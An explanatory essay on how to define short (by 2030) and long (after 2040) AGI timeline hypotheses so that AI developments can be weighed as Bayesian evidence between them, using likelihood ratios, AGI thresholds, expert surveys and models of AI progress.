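# How to state short and long AGI timelines so that AI developments count as evidence between them

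## Why a date alone predicts nothing about a new AI model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and informed people's timelines differ by decades. In November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for a strong form of AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the rival essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years. Both groups set out their views together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

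When a new model is released, two commentators may agree on every fact about it but disagree about whether it is a sign that AGI is near or far off. According to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on the existing trend in AI capabilities in 2025, but the public saw it as a flop.

To tell whether a release favours early or late AGI, we need two hypotheses to compare. The short hypothesis is that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. The long hypothesis is that it arrives after the end of 2040, or never. Neither covers arrival from 2031 to 2040. We also need an observation, meaning a development described precisely enough to have a probability. The description has to state what happens, how it is measured and by when.

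### Bayes' rule and the strength of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief after an observation. In its odds form, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives in words, it comes to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

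Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy. Before the test, the odds that a person is sick are 1 to 99. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/9, or 10, so the new odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

A sick person has a 90% probability of testing positive, which statisticians call the likelihood, but a person who tests positive has only a 9% probability of being sick. It is easy to confuse these two kinds of probability when discussing AI. "If AGI were four years away, we would be seeing models like this one" states a likelihood, and it may well be true. To get the probability of AGI in four years, we also need the old odds and the likelihood of seeing such models if AGI were twenty years away.

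The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under the short hypothesis divided by its probability under the long one. A ratio above one favours the short hypothesis, and a ratio below one favours the long one. The ratio changes only the odds between those two hypotheses. The new probability of AGI by 2030 also depends on how probable the observation was if AGI arrives in the middle decade, which neither hypothesis covers.

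The philosopher Ian Hacking named the principle behind this use of the ratio the "law of likelihood", and the statistician Richard Royall built a theory of evidence on it in 1997. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) restates the law, which says that an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Royall proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong evidence. For example, if a coin either has two heads or is fair, three heads in a row favour the two-headed coin by 8 to 1, and five in a row by 32 to 1. Few single news items about AI provide evidence nearly that strong.

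How strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. James Hawthorne points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* that an observation a thousand times less probable under both hypotheses would be exactly as strong as evidence. A development that astonishes everybody may therefore not change the odds between early and late AGI.

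### Simple and composite hypotheses

The law as Royall used it requires each hypothesis to give the observation a probability, which AGI dates do not do. Statisticians call a hypothesis that meets this condition simple, such as "This coin lands heads with probability 0.7". "This coin is biased towards heads" is a composite hypothesis. It does not meet the condition because it can be true in several ways, each with its own probability for the observation.

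Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. We can't tell whether this favours "biased towards heads" over "fair" without saying how probable each possible bias is. A fair coin gives six heads about 21% of the time, a coin with a bias of 0.6 about 25%, and a coin with a bias of 0.9 about 1%. If the bias could only be 0.6, six heads slightly favour "biased towards heads". If 0.6 and 0.9 are equally probable, the average for a biased coin is 13%, so six heads favour "fair".

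The weights are a judgement made before the tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some statisticians refuse to compute likelihoods for composite hypotheses because they think such judgements are too subjective for an account of evidence.

### What a date leaves open

Like "biased towards heads" for a coin, "AGI by the end of 2030" doesn't specify how probable any particular result is. Suppose a company will release a model next month and publish its score on a hard benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The probability of a score above 80% depends on the path to AGI as well as the date. If AGI comes at the end of a steady climb, next month's model should be somewhat better than the last. But today's methods might instead stall, with scores staying flat for two years and a new method succeeding in 2029. Both paths lead to AGI by 2030, but they imply different scores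 for next month's model. The long hypothesis also leaves the path open. Scores might level off soon, or they might reach the top of every benchmark while AI still fails at work that no benchmark captures.

Each case lacks a progress model, meaning an account of what drives or limits AI progress that is specific enough to predict both arrival dates and observations.

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for earlier predictions that could test this one. He found only some by Anthropic's chief executive about the share of code that AI would write. He thought that share was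 a poor measure because it has no clear relation to how much more useful work gets done, so he had to supply his own predictions.

So he built the path himself. He assumed smooth progress without a sudden breakthrough, took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, shortened it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards from a powerful AI that finishes training in March 2027. Among the results were these expectations for engineering inside an AI company:

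| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not, by the time an engineer would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |

By December 2026, on this path, AI could do virtually all research engineering.

Anyone inside such a company could check these figures, but they depend on the assumption of smooth progress. A different assumption with the same date would have produced different figures. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and thought it would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough. In that case, models might have stayed on the old, slower trend through June 2026 and jumped later. Finding models still on that trend in June would then be strong evidence against the smooth path and much weaker evidence against the breakthrough.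 How strongly it counts against the date depends on how much of the 6% one had assigned to each path.

*AI 2027* set out its path in advance, so its predictions could be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This counts against the scenario, but much less against the short hypothesis, because at a constant 65% of the pace, the events the scenario spread over 2025 to 2027 would still be over before the end of 2030.

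People with opposite views about the long run can also have much the same expectations for next year. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both the *AI 2027* and the *Normal Technology* camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. In Asterisk, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But Narayanan and Kapoor, from the *Normal Technology* camp, doubt that high scores mean a job is easy to automate. If both camps consider a record score equally likely, its likelihood ratio is one, and even an impressive score isn't evidence for either view.

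The agreement is weaker than it sounds, though, because two people can both call an outcome possible when one gives it 30% and the other 90%, a likelihood ratio of three. The camps also don't match the short and long hypotheses, since two of the three *AI 2027* medians fall in the middle decade.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) first wrote out the slowest and fastest courses of events he could defend, then asked which observations would tell them apart. Scores on mathematics benchmarks improve in both scenarios. In the slow one, the gains stay within well-defined problems that have a right answer, while in the fast one they spread to messy work such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's internal files. Success at messy work is therefore the thing to watch, which he could not have learned from the two dates alone. His scenarios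 are extremes, however, and the slow one stops in 2035. Estimating a likelihood for the whole short or long hypothesis also requires the cases in between.

### Three requirements for updating

The LessWrong forum post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* (Max H, 2024) gives three conditions that people tend to skip when they say that a piece of AI news has changed their minds.

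One necessary skill is imagining a world in which each hypothesis is true, in enough mechanical detail to work out what else would happen there. This takes no effort with a bent coin or a sick patient. With somebody else's view of how AI will develop, Max H thinks it is probably harder than stating the view so well that its holders would take you for one of them. A person can imagine such a world from a model of AI progress, but not from a date alone, because a date doesn't specify a single world.

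Forecasters also need at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explains most of the evidence. A detective who has no idea how the murder could have happened cannot judge how probable a clue would be if the butler did it. A single concrete hypothesis can sometimes be compared with a catch-all, the part of a hypothesis left for explanations nobody has written down. But a forecaster who expects late AGI only because "something will get in the way", or early AGI only because "something will work", has nothing but a catch-all and cannot tell whether next month's score should be surprising.

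The remaining condition is not to count dependent observations twice. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent given each hypothesis. A second positive result from the same medical test adds little if whatever caused a false positive the first time would cause it again. Max H gives the example of a theory that failed to predict GPT-4 and how well training on human feedback would control it. That failure counts against the theory. But after those developments, the success of another technique for adjusting such models was hardly surprising on any theory, so it should not count against this one again.

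When a hypothesis covers several possible models, multiplying the probabilities of individual observations can give the wrong answer. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.6 or 0.9, with each equally likely. The probability of heads on one toss is 0.75, and multiplying 0.75 by itself gives about 0.56 for two heads. The correct figure is 0.585, because a first head makes the higher bias more probable. The tosses are independent only if the exact bias is given. For a run of AI developments, one therefore has to combine the observations within each progress model before averaging across models.

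Max H also argues that people can update without settling on prior probabilities, by working with likelihood ratios and leaving the prior odds to others. This is right for simple hypotheses but only half right for AGI dates. The prior odds between short and long timelines can wait, but the weights inside each hypothesis are also prior probabilities, and the likelihood ratio can't be calculated without them. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that individual models need prior probabilities too. A model usually leaves some quantities open, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, and its likelihood can be calculated only after someone assigns probabilities to their possible values.

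A date claim becomes testable against an observation in five steps:

1. Fix the outcome: what counts as AGI, and by which dates.
2. List the progress models under which the short hypothesis could be true, and those under which the long one could, with a catch-all for each.
3. Work out how probable each progress model made the observation.
4. Give each progress model a weight, its share of the hypothesis's probability, so that the weights inside each hypothesis sum to one. The weights must date from before the observation, or it counts twice.
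5. Average the probabilities within each hypothesis by those weights, and divide the short average by the long one.

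## Choosing the AGI threshold and the dates

Whether a progress model belongs to the short or the long hypothesis depends on when it leads to AGI, so the definition of AGI has to be chosen first. Small differences in wording can shift the date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* offers two guesses. Respondents may have pictured a world where AI is better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as priest, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions.

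### Definitions in use

The definition "AI that matches people across most cognitive work" doesn't specify which work counts, how good the AI has to be, how much it may cost, or whether it must be doing the work or only be able to do it. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the word AGI with narrower milestones, including the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets a threshold for the whole economy. Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, provides two more thresholds. Its moderator wanted questions precise enough to show that the participants really disagreed.

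| Threshold | What has to be true | Requires physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | No |
| SAR | AI can do all AI research and development by itself, so that human researchers are no longer needed | No |
| Remote jobs | AI can replace people in 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023 | No |
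| TED-AI | AI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work | No |
| Economic activity | AI can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet | Yes |
| Energy use | Humanity or its descendants use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 | Yes |

In the debate, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave a median estimate of 13 years for the remote-jobs threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint than she did, but here all three were estimating the same threshold. Most of the gap must therefore come from their views of how AI progresses.

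Erdil's 40-year estimate combined two such views. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on growth in computing power captures most of what matters, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he expected AGI to take much longer, because he saw no other clear path to it. He was even more sceptical about the energy threshold, because he distrusted arguments for such extreme conclusions and could imagine a compelling story on either side.

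One person's dates also vary with the threshold. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt uses Cotra's measure, parity. AI reaches parity in a field when firing everyone who works in it would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to sustain AI and win wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing. Cotra's medians for two similar milestones are early 2030 and mid 2032. Her median therefore falls within the short hypothesis if AGI means automated AI research, but in the middle decade if it also means automated industry.

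Converting dates from one threshold to another by adding the difference between their medians overstates the delay. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking very long, which makes the median for the later milestone later than the typical length of the steps would suggest. He also thinks TED-AI is more likely to follow quickly if research parity comes early.

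A threshold can also be so low that AI has already passed it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a Google DeepMind scale with five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", requires only the ability of an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and Google DeepMind placed ChatGPT there in 2023. On that definition the short hypothesis is already true, so no new model can be evidence about it.

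In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once inside they cannot say when they entered it. He thinks the term is useful for planning from a distance and much less useful close up. His own threshold is the point at which AI both could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because most plans made today need to produce results before then. A software engineer choosing a career might reasonably care more about the Automated Coder. Either threshold works for computing a likelihood ratio, as long as it stays the same throughout.

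### A forecaster who is both short and long

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that many people who worry little about AI combine a very early date for AGI with a very late date for AI transforming the world. She proposes measuring the difference by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028, some people would expect it to produce centuries' worth of progress at the old human pace within months. Others would expect the same kind of change over several years. Sceptics think research would speed up modestly, or would need AI just to maintain its old pace.

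Imagine a forecaster who shares much of the sceptics' view. She expects AI to take over AI research soon but thinks that factories, regulation and habit will slow its effects on the economy. For simplicity, she considers only three paths and leaves out the middle decade:

| Path | Her probability | AGI means SAR | AGI means 95% of economic activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by 2030, economy by 2030 | 10% | Short | Short |
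| Research by 2030, economy after 2040 | 60% | Short | Long |
| Both after 2040, or never | 30% | Long | Long |

She gives the short hypothesis 70% if AGI means SAR and 10% if AGI means 95% of economic activity, even though her beliefs about the world are the same in both cases.

Suppose that by the end of 2027 an AI completes a month-long research project at a leading company without help. She thought this 80% likely on both paths with early research automation and 20% likely on the remaining path. With SAR as the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. With the economic threshold, the middle row moves to the long hypothesis, where it has two-thirds of the weight. The average probability of the research project under the long hypothesis is then 60%, and the ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.3.

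Economic news is strong evidence about the economic threshold and weak evidence about SAR, the reverse of news about AI research. Suppose a large jump in productivity by 2028 has a probability of 70% on the top path and 10% on the other two. The likelihood ratio is 7 for the economic threshold but only about 1.9 for SAR, because the short hypothesis for SAR also includes the path on which the economy changes slowly.

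These probabilities are invented, and a real forecaster might find it hard to justify so much weight on the middle path. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower transformation should probably also expect AI to take longer to automate science. She adds that those with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of AGI. When two commentators give different dates, it helps to check their definitions before looking for a disagreement about progress. FutureSearch, which tracks how well-known forecasters change their dates, had to apply one definition of AGI to all of them and admits that it does not fit some of their views well.

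### The middle decade and "never"

The short hypothesis ends in December 2030 and the long one begins in January 2041. Without a gap, AGI arriving one month and AGI arriving the next could fall under different hypotheses, even though the developments beforehand would be almost the same.

The drawback is that the gap leaves out dates many people find likely. Ord's median is 2038. Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI, which Ord also reports, has a median of 2030 but a long tail, with 13% on the US presidential term from 2033 to 2037 and 24% on all later terms. Someone with a distribution like this puts a good deal of probability on the middle decade.

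The likelihood ratio is still valid even if the short and long hypotheses leave out the middle decade, because it compares only those two. But the probability of AGI by 2030 depends on how likely all the possibilities are, so calculating it requires including that decade.

For example, take a person who starts with 30% on the short hypothesis, 40% on the middle decade and 30% on the long hypothesis. An observation then occurs that had a probability of 60% under the short hypothesis and 30% under the long one, a ratio of 2. The new probabilities depend on the first column below:

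| Probability of the observation if AGI arrives in 2031–2040 | Short, after | Middle, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 50% | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| 90% | 29% | 57% | 14% |

The short hypothesis ends up twice as probable as the long one in every row. But in the last row, the probability of AGI by 2030 falls from 30% to 29%, even though the observation favoured the short hypothesis over the long one by two to one. This could happen with news of steady progress that is too fast for the long hypothesis but best fits AGI arriving in the 2030s. So knowing that an observation "favours short timelines" is not enough to decide whether to raise the probability of AGI by 2030. Comparing the short hypothesis with every later date, instead of with the long hypothesis alone, would also give a different ratio.

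The long hypothesis includes the possibility that AGI never arrives. A question such as "When will we have AGI?" invites people to leave this out, because any year they give assumes that it will happen. The correction is one multiplication:

probability of AGI by a given year = probability that AGI ever arrives × probability that it arrives by that year if it ever does

Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. The probability of AGI by 2045 is then 40%, so 2045 is not the median date once "never" is included. Even forecasters with early medians usually assign some probability to AGI arriving very late. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% probability that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

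### What happens as 2030 approaches

Each month without AGI is evidence against the short hypothesis, and its likelihood ratio is easy to compute. Under the long hypothesis, a year before 2031 without AGI has a probability of one, while under the short hypothesis its probability depends on how likely AGI was to arrive that year.

A year without AGI counts more against the short hypothesis as the deadline gets closer. Suppose that at the start of 2026 the short hypothesis gave AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the five years to 2030. The probability of no AGI in 2026 was then four in five, so a 2026 without AGI has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If 2027 also passes without AGI, three of the four remaining years are left, and the ratio for that year is 0.75. It is 0.67 for 2028 and 0.5 for 2029. The four ratios multiply to 0.2, so someone who began with even odds and saw no other evidence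 would reach the start of 2030 with odds of 1 to 5 for the short hypothesis.

The loss depends on how much probability the forecast put on the dates that have passed, so a forecast can remain credible after the year it is best known for. In the distribution Ord describes, 2028 is Kokotajlo's most likely single year for TED-AI, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, so he thinks it more likely that it won't have. Ord worries that many people will nevertheless treat such views as discredited once the named year passes. He expects some of this in 2027, because media reports presented *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustrative scenario.

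The weights inside the short hypothesis also change. Once the earliest paths have failed, the remaining weight is on paths that reach AGI in 2029 or 2030, which may predict different developments. A forecaster who still uses the weights from 2025 will overestimate how surprising slow progress in 2028 is under the short hypothesis.

"AGI within five years" avoids the shrinking window of a fixed date, but it becomes a different hypothesis every year. It means by 2030 when stated in 2025 but by 2032 when stated in 2027, so evidence gathered for one version doesn't simply carry over to the next. A fixed date is easier to track. The end of 2030 is also a meaningful cutoff if, as some forecasters argue, the yearly chance of AGI falls once spending on computing power can no longer grow so fast.

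### Deliberate slowdowns

AGI could arrive after 2040 because it is very difficult to build or because governments stop companies from building it. Readers can't tell from a date alone whether a forecaster has included both possibilities.

Forecasters are not always sure whether their forecasts account for non-technical slowdowns. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that its published materials had implied an adjustment for them, though the team had not thought much about it and some members had assumed the opposite. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt writes that his forecasts "(mostly? probably?)" leave out aggressive policies to slow AI but include ordinary regulation, and that this may be a mistake. Newman excludes war, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause from his slow scenario.

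The United States and China might agree in 2028 to limit the computing power that companies may use to train AI. If the hypotheses are about what actually happens, the agreement would be strong evidence for the long one. If they are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, the agreement would end the comparison, because the condition would no longer hold. It would provide little evidence about whether AGI would have arrived by 2030 without it.

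A slowdown clause can change which hypothesis a piece of technical news favours. If an AI carried out a serious cyberattack by itself, that would suggest the technology is advancing quickly, but it might also make governments more likely to impose a long pause. The attack probably favours the short hypothesis if the clause is included. Otherwise the two effects compete, and the result depends on how likely a pause was.

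The conditional version is simpler to use with technical evidence, provided that both hypotheses have the same condition. "AGI by 2030 if nobody slows it down" and "AGI after 2040 for any reason" are not competing hypotheses, because both can be true. Anyone deciding how to prepare for AGI still needs the unconditional probability, which has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

### A survey that tested the wording

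The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, economists, policy experts, people from the AI industry, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's first survey of the panel, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. The third scenario, moderate progress, lies between them.

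The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these as the chances of each scenario, which it had not asked about.

The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, showed how far apart the answers to three similar questions can be. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a probability of 23%. She also thinks the panel's most common choice would be "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then:

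0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The institute, however, had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". If she expects 86% of panellists to choose it when progress is rapid and about 20% when it isn't, her best answer is 35% under the survey's scoring rule and 20% under another common rule. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely could therefore correctly answer 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring. At least one panellist admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too.

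The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas researchers can score predictions of the panel's votes. It also said that it trusts the panel more than any individual expert and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. These are good reasons to include such a question. But as titotal notes, two people can both give a 50% probability that the panel will choose "rapid" for different reasons. One may think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening, while the other may be unsure how the panellists will vote. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is, so titotal recommends asking them for that probability directly and adding questions that can be scored.

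A separate objection was that even the slow scenario assumes fast progress. It includes robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on the site Metaculus, who tend to expect rapid AI progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The critic who raised this objection put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

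The software part of the objection looks much weaker now. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about three hours. Still, the reply concedes a point that matters for evidence about timelines. If "slow" covers both a complete stall and AI that does half of all day-long software jobs, we cannot tell from the 28% how probable the experts thought either one was.

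For its survey of April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI more closely. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results:

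| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

The experts expect AI to handle long software tasks twenty years before AGI arrives, which is another reason not to use those tasks as a stand-in for AGI. The institute has improved the wording by asking for a probability, but the question is still about the panel's verdict. A footnote to the results also describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

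The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel recognises AGI before 2100, and they give a 20% chance that it does not. On the same assumption, they give a 25% chance that recognition comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians taken across many people do not combine exactly. They suggest that in spring 2026 the typical expert put most of the probability on the long hypothesis and well under 20% on the short one.

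The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used progress scenarios differently. For many of the questions, forecasters estimated how likely an event would be if AI progress followed a particular scenario. Comparing early and late AGI requires likelihoods like these, but the scenarios would still have to be matched to dates.

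## Models of progress that lead to early or late AGI

Forecasters who give reasons for an early or late date usually rely on one or more of five models of progress. First, AI may speed up the research that improves it. Second, progress may depend on inputs, chiefly computing power, that cannot keep growing at today's rate. Third, today's AI may lack some human ability, such as learning on the job. Fourth, AI may need experience that it can gain only slowly, by working in the real world. Fifth, governments and companies may hold development back. Several can be true at once, and many forecasters combine them.

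### AI that does AI research

An AI that writes the code for experiments lets its developer run more of them and find better algorithms sooner. These make better AI, which speeds up the next round of research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) expresses this loop in equations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, considers it the best existing model of how AI research could become automated, but says he doesn't trust it very much.

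The model has three stages. AI takes over coding, until a company could replace its whole coding staff with an Automated Coder. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, until it equals the best human researcher and counts as a SAR. From then on, AI improves itself without human researchers. The same loop operates throughout:

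1. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
2. Coding labour, from people and AI, combines with the computing power available for experiments. Each is of limited use without the other, so even a vast supply of AI coders must wait for experiments to run.
3. The rate of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
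4. Research effort makes the software more efficient, but every improvement makes the next one harder to find.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency, S, is proportional to research effort divided by S^β, so a larger β means that good ideas run out faster. If coding and computing power stay fixed while research taste improves in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress can then keep accelerating without new chips if m is larger than β, because each improvement speeds up the next. If m is smaller, progress slows unless something else grows.

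Eli Lifland, another author, has median settings of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these settings, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. But he is very unsure of them, and in 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster.

This progress model favours early dates. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder under Lifland's settings. He moved this to mid 2032 to allow for errors in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median for a SAR was 2031. Both have since moved to earlier dates, and in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

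If the loop is real, AI should speed up engineers at AI companies by a growing factor. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate that factor than any benchmark if he had good data on it. If AGI is near, he also expects time horizons to keep doubling at their current pace or faster. He would take a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for short timelines, and only a doubling as evidence for long ones.

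The figures that companies publish are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But when code takes less effort to produce, engineers write programs that would not have been worth a person's time before, so progress may have increased by much less than a factor of eight.

### Progress that follows its inputs

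Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AGI will come "this decade or bust". He attributes the past decade's progress to growth in the computing power behind the leading models, which has increased more than fourfold a year. That growth cannot continue much beyond 2030, because there would not be enough chips, electricity or money. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest ones. The chance of AGI in any given year would therefore fall sharply, though Patel admits that "bust" is an exaggeration.

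His argument mainly affects the middle decade. Suppose AGI has an 8% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2030 if it has not arrived already. The yearly chance might then fall to 2%, or it might stay the same:

| Yearly chance after 2030 | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI in 2031–2040 | AGI after 2040, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| 8% | 34% | 37% | 29% |

Someone who comes to accept Patel's argument can thus nearly double the probability of the long hypothesis without changing that of the short one.

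Spending figures support the claim that this growth must end. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year for another four years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output.

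The weaker part of the argument is the step from computing power to progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The same day, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the industry's best, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). If a company can advance the frontier without much larger training runs, a limit on their size after 2030 need not stop progress.

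But researchers also need computing power to discover algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli adds that when AI makes researchers more productive, employers have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. Part of a speed-up that seems to come from AI may therefore come from the larger budget. The research-loop and input-growth models predict much the same acceleration while budgets keep rising, but their predictions differ once budgets level off.

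Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from growth in computing power, because certain algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Most of that gain would not have appeared without larger runs. Davidson still thinks this matters little for whether AI could improve itself on a fixed supply of chips. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes too little in that time to distort the result much. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens but doesn't remove Patel's case for a sharp fall after 2030, since budgets for experiments would level off too.

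If the rate of progress depends on how fast its inputs grow, progress should speed up when companies find a new input that is still cheap to expand, and slow down once that input becomes expensive. Something like this speed-up happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up came at about the time companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

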